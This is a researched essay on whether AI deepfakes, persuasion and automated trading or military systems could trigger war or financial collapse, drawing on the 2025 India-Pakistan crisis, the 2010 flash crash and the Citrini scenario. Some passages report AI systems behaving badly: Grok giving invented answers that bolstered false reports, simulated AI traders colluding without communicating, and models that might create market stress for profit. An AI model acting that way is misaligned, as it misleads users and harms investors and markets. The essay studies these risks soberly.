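On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites across the border. The two nuclear-armed states fought for four days before a ceasefire on 10 May. People in both countries were angry and had access to generative AI, so the crisis is a fair test of what the stories predict.

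False content did spread. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts on X, including 179 from verified accounts. Only 73 of the 437, about one in six, carried a Community Note, a correction written by the platform's users. The posts were selected for study, so these figures don't show what share of all posts were false. Much of the material didn't need AI. People reposted old footage from other conflicts, or added captions and patriotic music to video game clips, some of which drew millions of views.

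Television made the disinformation worse. On 9 May the Hindi news channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, according to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025). Other channels reported an invasion of Karachi, but neither side's forces had crossed the border.

The clearest case of a deepfake fooling journalists is a video in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appears to admit losing two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference from December 2024. A detection tool rated the audio 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated and the visuals only 3 per cent, so a synthetic voice had apparently been put over mostly real footage. On 8 May News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video, and the Times of India,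 The Statesman and the Free Press Journal published stories based on it. The three newspapers later removed or rewrote their stories.

Anyone looking for a correction could find one within about a day. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) reproduces a post from 8 May that warned of AI alteration. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published a full debunking at 1:15 the next afternoon (Chatterjee, 2025, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*). But a day is a very long time in a missile crisis, and the whole war in *Artificial Escalation* takes less than two hours.

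A fake also reached Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who boasted to the Senate that The Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Fact-Check* established that the newspaper had printed no such article and that the front page he used appears to be AI-generated. But The Free Press Journal's *Pakistan FM Quotes Fake Telegraph Article Praising PAF In Senate* dates the speech to 15 May, five days after the battle had ended in a ceasefire.

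It is much less clear how many ordinary people believed any of this. A view may last two seconds, and people sometimes share things they know to be false. The Reuters Institute found that one Indian account with almost 100,000 followers openly defended spreading disinformation as a way to confuse the enemy. The newsrooms' decisions to publish are better evidence of belief than the view counts, because the newsrooms were risking their reputations.

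### Did a fake change a military decision?

The fakes that spread during the four-day conflict cannot explain India's decision to strike, the most important of the conflict, because India made it before most of them existed. BOOM's managing editor, Jency Jacob, told the Reuters Institute that misinformation surged in the early hours of the Indian attack. The public was angry about a real massacre at Pahalgam. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the political scientist Christopher Clary writes that the debate after the massacre was only about the form and scale of India's response, not whether it would attack.

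An effect on later decisions is harder to rule out. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), an interview-based study by the British think tank BASIC, found that the escalation was mainly deliberate, but that intense domestic and rhetorical pressure made the crisis more volatile. This gives some support to the idea that public anger narrows leaders' choices. A separate BASIC commentary adds that the governments lost control of information more than in past crises, which made the four days feel disproportionately intense. Neither finding distinguishes anger over real deaths from anger over invented ones.

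The Center for the Study of Organized Hate goes further and asserts that online disinformation fed real-world escalation, but the effects it names are on public opinion and diplomatic narratives. Showing escalation would require evidence of an order that a commander would not have given without the disinformation. Neither BASIC's chronology of the fighting nor Clary's account of the opening strikes traces such an order to a fake. Washington became alarmed about nuclear escalation on 9 May because of intelligence that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile.

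One likely explanation is that the fakes were mostly about things the armed forces could check. Pakistan's air force knew how many JF-17s it had, and Indian generals knew that they had not taken Karachi. A deepfake of Donald Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack had more than 344,000 views on Facebook before Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) debunked it. Pakistan could have checked for that attack too, because it was supposed to have happened on Pakistani soil. A fake would be more dangerous if it concerned something a government can't see, such as an order inside the enemy's headquarters, and arrived when there was no time to ask.

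The conflict also produced a small civilian example of software being misled by false reports. When people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether Indian forces had really entered Pakistan or destroyed Karachi's port, it often gave invented or outdated answers that made the stories more credible, according to the Delhi fact-checker Uzair Rizvi. Geipel expects the problem to grow as language models draw on an internet that contains more planted falsehoods and more text from other models. The example is only weak evidence that false posts could mislead a military warning system, which would also have radar and satellite data to check them against. That data would offer less protection if the system's designers had made it treat online uproar as a signal in itself, as Beijing does with its threshold for online protest in *The Machine Beneath*.

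### The Iran war of 2026

The claims about the Iran war are stronger but less detailed. An AI Frontiers commentary groups it with Ukraine and Gaza as a conflict in which people used automated campaigns and deepfakes to make false information go viral. According to the commentary, such tools have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and promoted them online.

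If that is right, a fabricated image can get past the staff who are supposed to filter what a leader sees. But the commentary does not identify which image fooled which leader, for how long, or what the leader then did. A politician who reposts a fake may have believed it or just found it useful. AI Frontiers itself finds no link between the decision to go to war and the fears that AI escalation scenarios have raised. The case is therefore some evidence that leaders can be deceived, but hardly any that a deception has led to military action.

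### How far can AI-written persuasion move people?

Experiments measure belief more directly than view counts do. In a 2024 study, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, write articles that made the same claims. They then surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read no article on a claim, 24.4 per cent agreed with it, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

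A rise of 19 percentage points from one article is large, but it is slightly smaller than the rise human propagandists achieved, so the old model's main advantage was that it saved labour. Respondents answered straight after reading, when the effect was probably strongest, and they saw no opposing arguments.

Newer models can respond to a person's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

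That result counts against the emphasis *Invisible Force* places on messages built for each target. In another of the book's commentaries, Major Jessica Dawson cites research in which advertisements matched to people's personalities won up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. But clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller step than changing one's mind about a war. The British experiment suggests that an attacker would do better with a chatbot that produces many plausible facts, some of them false, than with a secret psychological profile. The attacker would also need people to sit through the conversation, as the volunteers had agreed to do.

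In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, demand limits the influence of falsehoods, because most people see little misinformation and those who seek it out can already find plenty without AI. Better fakes add little when crude ones already satisfy the people who want them. The popularity of video-game footage in May 2025 fits this argument well. The video of the Pakistani general fits it less well, because the newspapers wanted an official admission, which a recycled clip of an explosion could not have provided.

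### From belief to riots and war

There is evidence that false beliefs can contribute to riots. After a teenager stabbed three girls to death in Southport, England, in July 2024, false posts claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and rioters attacked a mosque the next day and asylum hotels within the week. The posts did not rely on deepfakes. But the anger began with real killings, as at Pahalgam, so it is hard to know how much violence the false claim added. *Invisible Force* makes the stronger assumption that an attacker can enrage a country over events that never happened.

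There is much less evidence that a riot could lead to a war. A government that mistook a riot for a foreign operation would have to name a culprit and accept the risks of striking it. Pahalgam shows how quickly a government can name a culprit. India accused Pakistan within a day, though Clary notes that it released little evidence. Pakistan called the attack a "false flag", meaning that India had staged or exploited it to blame Pakistan. This supports the idea that rivals assume the worst of each other, but both governments were drawing on decades of hostility and earlier attacks. Because the event was a massacre by gunmen rather than a riot, it doesn't show a government going to war over unrest it had misread.

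False beliefs may even have made the fighting easier to stop. Most of the prominent fakes of May 2025 portrayed the audience's own side as winning, and both governments declared victory when the ceasefire came. BASIC lists face-saving stories among the factors that helped contain earlier crises between India and Pakistan. A public that thinks it has won has less reason to demand more strikes, although nobody has measured whether this effect mattered in 2025.

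BASIC warns that each side now believes it controlled the escalation, which could encourage both to take greater risks in the next crisis. Deepfakes of the enemy admitting defeat would strengthen that confidence among people who still believe they are real.

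## How do the stories bring in financial collapse?

The scenarios bring in financial collapse in three main ways: trading systems crash the market on their own, AI destroys the incomes that people and companies need to repay their loans, or a hostile state attacks banks, payments or the public's confidence in them. Scenarios about money are easier to check than scenarios about angry crowds, because false news can move share prices within minutes and price records show by how much.

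All three plots depend on contagion, the spread of a shock from one institution, market or country to others that were previously sound. One route is a fire sale, in which falling prices force some owners to sell, and their sales push prices down further. For example, a fund might hold $100 million of shares, bought with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of borrowed money, and have promised its lender to hold no more than five dollars of shares for every dollar of its own. If the shares fall by 5 per cent, the fund has $95 million of shares but only $15 million of its own money, so it can keep only $75 million of shares. It has to sell $20 million, about a fifth of its holdings, while the market is falling.

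Contagion can also come from common exposure, when many institutions own the same assets or depend on the same borrowers, so one piece of bad news hurts them all. In a run, customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. A run can ruin even a sound bank, because banks lend out most of their deposits and cannot call the loans back quickly.

### Trading systems that sell together

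In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011), the physicist Alex Hoffmann runs a hedge fund in Geneva with a program, VIXAL-4, that looks for signs of fear and bets on how that fear will move prices. The program profits from a bet against an airline just before one of its planes crashes. It then makes larger and larger bets, which alarm the fund's managers. The story is set around a real event on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In the novel, the program helps cause the plunge, and Hoffmann tries to destroy it but fails.

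The novel's serious idea is that a program that profits from fear has an incentive to create it, even though VIXAL-4 itself is an old-fashioned hostile machine. The Bank of England similarly warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, though it presented this as a risk, not as something it had seen.

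Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional accident in July 2028, the "Great Agentic Cascade." A minor bug disables a large internet provider, and its customers' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies classify the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities order blackouts. As in the collision stories, one side's software misclassifies the other side's precautions as an attack.

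Large financial institutions in this story have procedures that keep them out of trouble. But millions of small investors have set their agents to exploit unusual price movements, and the agents' strategies interact so wildly that all markets have to close temporarily. This step is hard to assess. If the strategies are as varied as the story requires, many agents should want to buy what others are selling, which would tend to steady prices.

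*Where will AI strike first?* (Thomas, 2026) assumes the opposite. Trading systems trained on the same data interpret an ambiguous headline the same way and sell at once, and people who see prices fall sell too. This is closer to what officials worry about. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, named correlated market behaviour as one of four main AI-related vulnerabilities. The others were dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models or data.

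Thomas also claims that AI systems already move most of the money on major exchanges, which is misleading. Computers execute most trades, but many of them just follow fixed rules. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, three-quarters of the firms were using AI, but only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey also covered uses outside trading, such as fraud checks and customer service. Firms have probably handed over more decisions to AI since then.

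The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 gives some direct evidence about trading. Exchange-traded funds that used AI to pick shares replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed funds took more than a year. Some of the AI-driven funds traded even more in the turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF read as a possible sign of herding. But these funds were few and small, and people were also selling in a hurry that month.

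Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) why the speed of AI systems would matter even if they were well made. In a crisis, a bank or fund has to choose between staying in the market, which helps to steady it, and selling before the others do, because the last to sell gets the worst price. AI systems can make that choice and act on it almost immediately, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Central banks have often used a weekend to arrange a rescue, and they would lose that time. Danielsson and Uthemann add that the same systems could calm a market by quickly concluding that it was safe to stay. They propose that the authorities have their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically.

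Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI traders would follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to people. Each trader receives a private clue about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models followed the crowd less than the human traders had and relied more on their own clues. But when the researchers explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when herding was profitable.

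Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a different problem in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders learned by trial and error to hold back from competing with each other, without communicating. That makes prices less informative and costs other investors money, but it is not a crash. Neither experiment included borrowed money and lenders demanding repayment, which are what turn a fall in prices into a fire sale.

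### From layoffs to mortgages

The best-known recent scenario of AI and financial collapse is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. James van Geelen, the firm's founder, wrote it with the entrepreneur Alap Shah. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is at 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. The collapse it describes has almost nothing to do with trading systems. The writers call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

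The trouble begins because AI works well enough for companies to lay off office workers. Their profits rise, and they spend part of the savings on more AI. ServiceNow, a real company that charges for its office software per user, loses 15 per cent of its licences at clients that have cut 15 per cent of their staff. It responds by cutting its own staff and buying AI.

Normally, weaker sales would make companies cut spending on AI as well. The scenario's counterexample is a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so a slump gives it more reason to keep replacing staff with AI.

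The people who lose their jobs are unusually important to the economy because, by the scenario's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. They live on savings for two or three quarters, which hides the problem. Some take low-paid work, which pushes down wages there too. A 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts non-essential spending by 3 to 4 per cent, and by the second quarter of 2027 the United States is in recession.

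The recession becomes a financial crisis through private credit. As the Kent Clark Center's *Private Woes* explains, private credit managers raise money from large investors such as pension funds and insurers, usually lock it up for a long time, and lend it directly to companies. In the scenario, many of these loans paid for takeovers of software companies whose customers now build their own software with AI. In September 2027 the customer-service company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan, and its lenders mark the debt down to 58 cents on the dollar.

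Private credit funds lock up investors' money, which should prevent a run, and by the scenario's own account the losses should have been survivable. But large private credit managers own life insurers and have invested ordinary policyholders' savings in the same loans. When the loans go bad, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital against them. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets in a market that is already seizing up. This shared exposure leads to a fire sale without a run, and share prices crash in November 2027.

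By June 2028 the danger has reached the $13 trillion mortgage market. The borrowers have excellent credit records and were good risks when they borrowed, but many now earn less. House prices are down 11 per cent in a year in San Francisco and 9 per cent in Seattle. Missed payments are rising but are still well below 2008 levels, so a mortgage collapse is still only a fear in the memo.

### A story that moved the market

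The essay appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent and the Dow Jones index 1.7 per cent, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

The essay was only part of the cause. President Trump had threatened to raise tariffs to 15 per cent, and tension with Iran was growing. IBM lost 13.1 per cent after Anthropic released new coding tools, as Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) records. Shares in private credit managers had already dropped the week before, after a report that one of them, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. On 12 February, ten days before the essay, fear of AI had helped to push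 the S&P 500 down 1.6 per cent (Choe, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, 2026), a bigger fall than the one the essay became famous for.

The essay's influence is easier to see in particular shares. American Express fell 7.2 per cent, Mastercard 5.8 per cent and Visa 4.5 per cent. The essay discusses all three because in its scenario AI agents avoid card fees, and tariffs are not an obvious reason to sell card companies in particular. The economist Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that professional analysts must already have thought about AI's effect on these companies. He thought traders sold the shares the post had named because they expected others to do the same. If he is right, the essay set off a tiny version of the contagion it describes, but it soon faded. The Nasdaq index rose 1.1 per cent on the Tuesday, Claims Journal (2026)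 reports.

Economists and investors attacked the scenario. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told reporters it was "science fiction" and broke basic rules of accounting. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities made the most detailed reply, which Lichtenberg (2026) summarises in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year before. He also argued that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and that if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, computing power would become so expensive that people would be cheaper for some tasks.

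Flight's main objection is that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes. Demand would collapse only if wages vanished and the owners of capital spent none of their gains. Barro argues similarly in *Good Things Are Good* that people who stop paying delivery apps' fees can spend that money on something else. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, adds that AI would create tempting new things to buy.

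The accounting objection is right about "Ghost GDP", the essay's phrase for output that never circulates among consumers, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. But a slump can happen even if the owners of capital spend some of their income, contrary to what Flight suggests. Suppose $100 of income moves from workers who would have spent $90 to shareholders who spend $50 (both figures are invented). Consumption falls by $40, and demand falls too unless investment, exports or the government make up the difference. Investment in data centres, which is booming in the scenario, would make up some of it, and so would cheaper borrowing, since long-term interest rates fall from 4.3 to 3.2 per cent in the memo.

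The government's inaction is therefore the most doubtful step. In the scenario, politicians are only starting to consider proposals after a year of recession, when unemployment is above 10 per cent. Salman Ahmed of the fund manager Fidelity International told reporters that politicians "are not stupid people" and would protect displaced workers. In 2020 Congress passed a huge relief package within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. A permanent loss of income is a harder problem than a temporary one, but the government would still have time to send people money before the insurers had to sell.

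Other parts of the chain have held up better. The columnist Robert Armstrong and the analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated. Private credit was also under strain. Analysts at Citi (2026) saw renewed concern about loans to software companies but expected the problems to unfold over quarters or years, which fits the scenario's timetable quite well. The Blue Owl report shows that investors can ask for their money back from some private credit funds, so a run may be more likely than the essay suggests.

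Someone can reject the spiral without expecting a smooth transition. Cowen was among more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, who signed a statement about AI's effects called "We Must Act Now" in July 2026, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

### Rumours and false reports

A hostile state could try to damage a rival's finances by disabling its payment systems or by frightening people. Frightening people takes fewer resources, and there are real cases to learn from.

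On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell by more than 140 points, about 1 per cent, within minutes, and the S&P 500 briefly lost some $136 billion. Prices recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility.

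Ten years later, on 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 dipped by roughly 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said nothing had happened. The earlier hoax did more damage without a picture, presumably because it came from a news agency's real account. An attacker may therefore gain more from stealing the password to a trusted account than from generating a fake image.

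A rumour about a bank is harder to disprove than one about a building. Anyone in Washington could see that the White House was still standing, but a bank cannot prove that it would survive if all its customers withdrew their money, because it probably wouldn't. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023 after the bank announced real losses. More than 90 per cent of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers who waited risked losing money.

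In a British study from February 2025, the research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper tested whether false, AI-made posts suggesting that money in a bank was not safe could lead customers to move it. Of 500 bank customers surveyed, about a third said they would be extremely likely to move their money after seeing such posts, and another 27 per cent said somewhat likely. The researchers estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. But nobody moved any money in the study, and many people who say they would switch banks might not do it. Deposit insurance also gives most households a reason to leave their money where it is, if they remember that they have it.

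### The Binance theft

The largest recent test of financial confidence was a real theft. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026), but North Korea denies involvement.

On the first day, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said there was no sign of AI, but Binance's own report on 3 November described some use of it. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered program. Binance caught this, but the attackers had learned who worked on its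 wallets. In September they lured another employee into a fake job interview and got him to download malicious code. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines, and nine days later they reached the service that approves transfers.

According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, Binance did not specify what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the tool was the new element in the attack and that the fake recruiter, infected software and stolen passwords did not require a language model. The thieves also moved the money through thousands of transactions so quickly that the analytics firm Chainalysis suspected automation, but a simple script can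 move money that way. On this evidence, AI helped with one stage of a theft that relied mainly on deceiving people.

The contagion was mild. Bitcoin fell by nearly 5 per cent and Binance's own token by almost 10 per cent. Binance froze withdrawals for about 48 hours and promised to cover every loss. Khaleej Times' *Binance clients pull $4.7 billion after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026) reports that when Binance reopened, customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion, or around 3 per cent of the assets on the platform, and that analysts saw little effect on wider markets. If customers withdrew only 3 per cent after the biggest theft in the industry's history, it would probably be hard to empty a large, solvent institution with a fake post. A smaller one, without $6 billion to spare, might have failed. The attackers also had no reason to want a collapse, because it would have destroyed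 the value of what they had stolen.

### Money and war

Conflict and finance already affect each other in North Korea's case. International sanctions over its nuclear and missile programmes push the country towards theft, and the stolen money is believed to help pay for those programmes. This link works slowly, making a future war more dangerous without starting one.

War can also weaken a financial system that is already fragile. In *Private Credit’s Black Box + Why It’s Not 2008 (But Still Risky)*, Mallaby and Patterson say the supply shocks and market stress of the 2026 Iran war add to the risks in private credit. A scenario writer could have a war raise prices and interest rates just as AI is undermining borrowers.

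Writers rarely bring financial collapse into these stories. None of the four war stories counted earlier includes a market crash or a bank run among its steps. In the Citrini memo, India's currency falls by 18 per cent and, as Desmarais recounts in *AI doomsday?*, protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco, but no government threatens another. Thomas lists a market meltdown and a deepfake declaration of war as separate dangers and doesn't ask whether one could cause the other.

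Tom Clancy's older novel *Debt of Honor* (1994), which has no AI, does connect a financial attack with a war. Japanese conspirators sabotage the records of American share trading so that nobody knows who owns what, while Japanese forces seize American islands in the Pacific. The sabotage keeps Washington busy during a war that its enemies have already chosen to start. Clancy therefore doesn't have to explain why a government would answer a financial loss with force, which is the hardest step. After the Binance theft, the FBI published 628 cryptocurrency addresses and asked companies to block them. Trump told reporters "I'm not concerned," according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

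## Is a flash war like a stock-market flash crash?

A flash war is a war that automated systems bring about before people can understand or stop what is happening. The idea comes from the stock market, and writers who warn of a flash war usually cite the crash of 6 May 2010, the event behind *The Fear Index*. Investigators know almost second by second what happened in that crash, so we can check which parts of it could also happen between two armed forces.

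### What happened on 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which oversee American futures and share trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the report's summary. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

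At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that kept its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of that size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

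High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding many contracts at once, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell by 3 per cent. They then passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called "hot-potato" trading. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume was high although few people wanted to buy, and the sell program was set to sell faster when volume rose. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

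At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased and more buyers had appeared. The price steadied and then rose, even though the sell program kept selling until about 2:51.

The five-second pause had stopped everybody in the E-Mini at once, but pauses in individual shares did not help, because firms stopped separately and took buyers away from a market that was still open. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy these shares had systems that stopped automatically when prices moved too far. Their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or some disaster had happened, and a significant number of firms left the market altogether. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others changed hands at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and the exchanges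 later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

### From the market to the battlefield

The best-known argument linking the flash crash to war comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly, the parts will sooner or later interact in a way nobody foresaw. Each such accident is unlikely, but with enough use one becomes almost certain.

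Scharre argues that competition makes these accidents more likely. Trading firms don't show each other their algorithms, and armed forces won't either, so nobody can test beforehand how rival systems will behave together. Rivals also have reason to feed each other false data and exploit any behaviour they can predict. Even if people supervise the machines, the machines can do a lot of damage before anyone steps in.

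Scharre's argument depends only on the claim that automated trading made the fall worse, which several analyses support. It doesn't depend on the regulators having identified the right cause. Scharre notes that other researchers dispute their account, and that in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. One of the CFTC's own commissioners, Chilton (2010), concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

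After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. Exchanges had to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Scharre's main point is that war has no equivalent, because there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". He repeated the warning in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), where he called the prospect of a flash war "downright disastrous". A missile strike also can't be cancelled afterwards, as a trade at an absurd price can. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that the market recovered quickly, while the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic.

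### When speed is dangerous

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what speed contributes, though it doesn't measure any real system. Suppose two countries each have a system that watches the other country's alert level and sets its own country's level in reply. The systems take turns, each multiplying the other side's latest level by a number *g*, called the gain. If the level starts at 1, it is *g*ⁿ after *n* replies.

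| Gain | Level after ten minutes, one reply | Level after ten minutes, a reply every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | about 56,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | about 0.002 |

With a gain of 1.2, each side's reply is a fifth stronger than the provocation. One such reply in ten minutes hardly matters, but 60 of them multiply the level of hostility by about 56,000. With a gain of 0.9, each reply is a tenth weaker than the provocation, and 60 of them end the crisis. So fast systems are dangerous only if the gain is above 1, and below 1 they calm a crisis sooner than slow ones would.

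If the two sides have different gains, the product of the two determines whether the crisis grows or fades. When a side with a gain of 1.2 faces one with a gain of 0.8, each pair of replies multiplies the escalation by 0.96, so the crisis slowly fades. One cautious government can therefore offset a jumpy one, as long as the product stays below 1.

The 2010 sell program had a very low gain by itself. Under its 9 per cent rule, selling 100 contracts would add only nine to its sales in the next minute. Its selling could feed on itself only if other traders turned each contract it sold into more than 11 contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 11), and hot-potato trading pushed in that direction. Testing the program alone would not have revealed the danger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, which may work as intended by themselves but contribute to serious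 harm in a network.

The model also helps with the collision stories, which have only a handful of important steps, each approved by people. Reaching 56,000 in three replies instead of 60 would require a gain of about 38. In those stories, governments answer a show of force with a missile strike, and a missile strike with a nuclear weapon. Slowing the software would do little good if each reply were still that much bigger than the last.

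Speed and gain are separate in the model, but in a real crisis they probably affect each other. People who have to respond quickly can't check much and may assume the worst. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warns that autonomous systems could undermine "the security of time", the chance that sustained thought will lead countries to back away from nuclear war. But a fast machine might also lower the gain. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre suggests training an AI to argue that a missile alarm is false, for example by checking whether somebody has loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket.

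A cap on the alert level stops the growth. Suppose neither system may go above level 10 without a person's approval. With a gain of 1.2 and a reply every 10 seconds, the spiral reaches the cap after 130 seconds and stays there. If only one side has the cap, the other side's level stops at 12, which is 1.2 times the highest level it has to answer. The side with the cap is then less ready than its enemy.

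A pause is less reliable, because it may only delay the escalation. If both systems stop for five of the ten minutes, the level reaches about 240 instead of 56,000, but if they then carry on as before, it reaches 56,000 five minutes later. To prevent that, the pause has to change how the systems reply. If people use it to find the mistake and bring the gain down to 0.9, a level of 10 falls below 1 in less than four minutes. The five-second stop in Chicago worked because it changed how the market responded, giving new buyers time to arrive.

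### How far the comparison holds

Military systems can be linked in the way trading programs are, as the American and Chinese alert systems are in *Artificial Escalation*. Militaries are also at least as secretive as Wall Street firms, and under at least as much pressure to be fast. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond to rivals whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A force that keeps people in every decision may lose to one that doesn't, just as a slow trader loses money to a quick one.

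Physical warfare is much slower, though. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says that AI won't fundamentally change how long missiles and aircraft take to arrive. He expects an exchange of missile salvoes to take several hours even in a highly automated war, and a ground invasion to take at least days. If a missile needs 20 minutes to reach its target, two countries can exchange only a few strikes in an hour, however quickly their computers select them.

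Military forces also run out of ammunition, which limits a flash war. Trading firms can pass the same contract back and forth repeatedly, but a ship can fire each missile only once. This limit may come very late, though. In Scharre's worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until its ammunition is gone.

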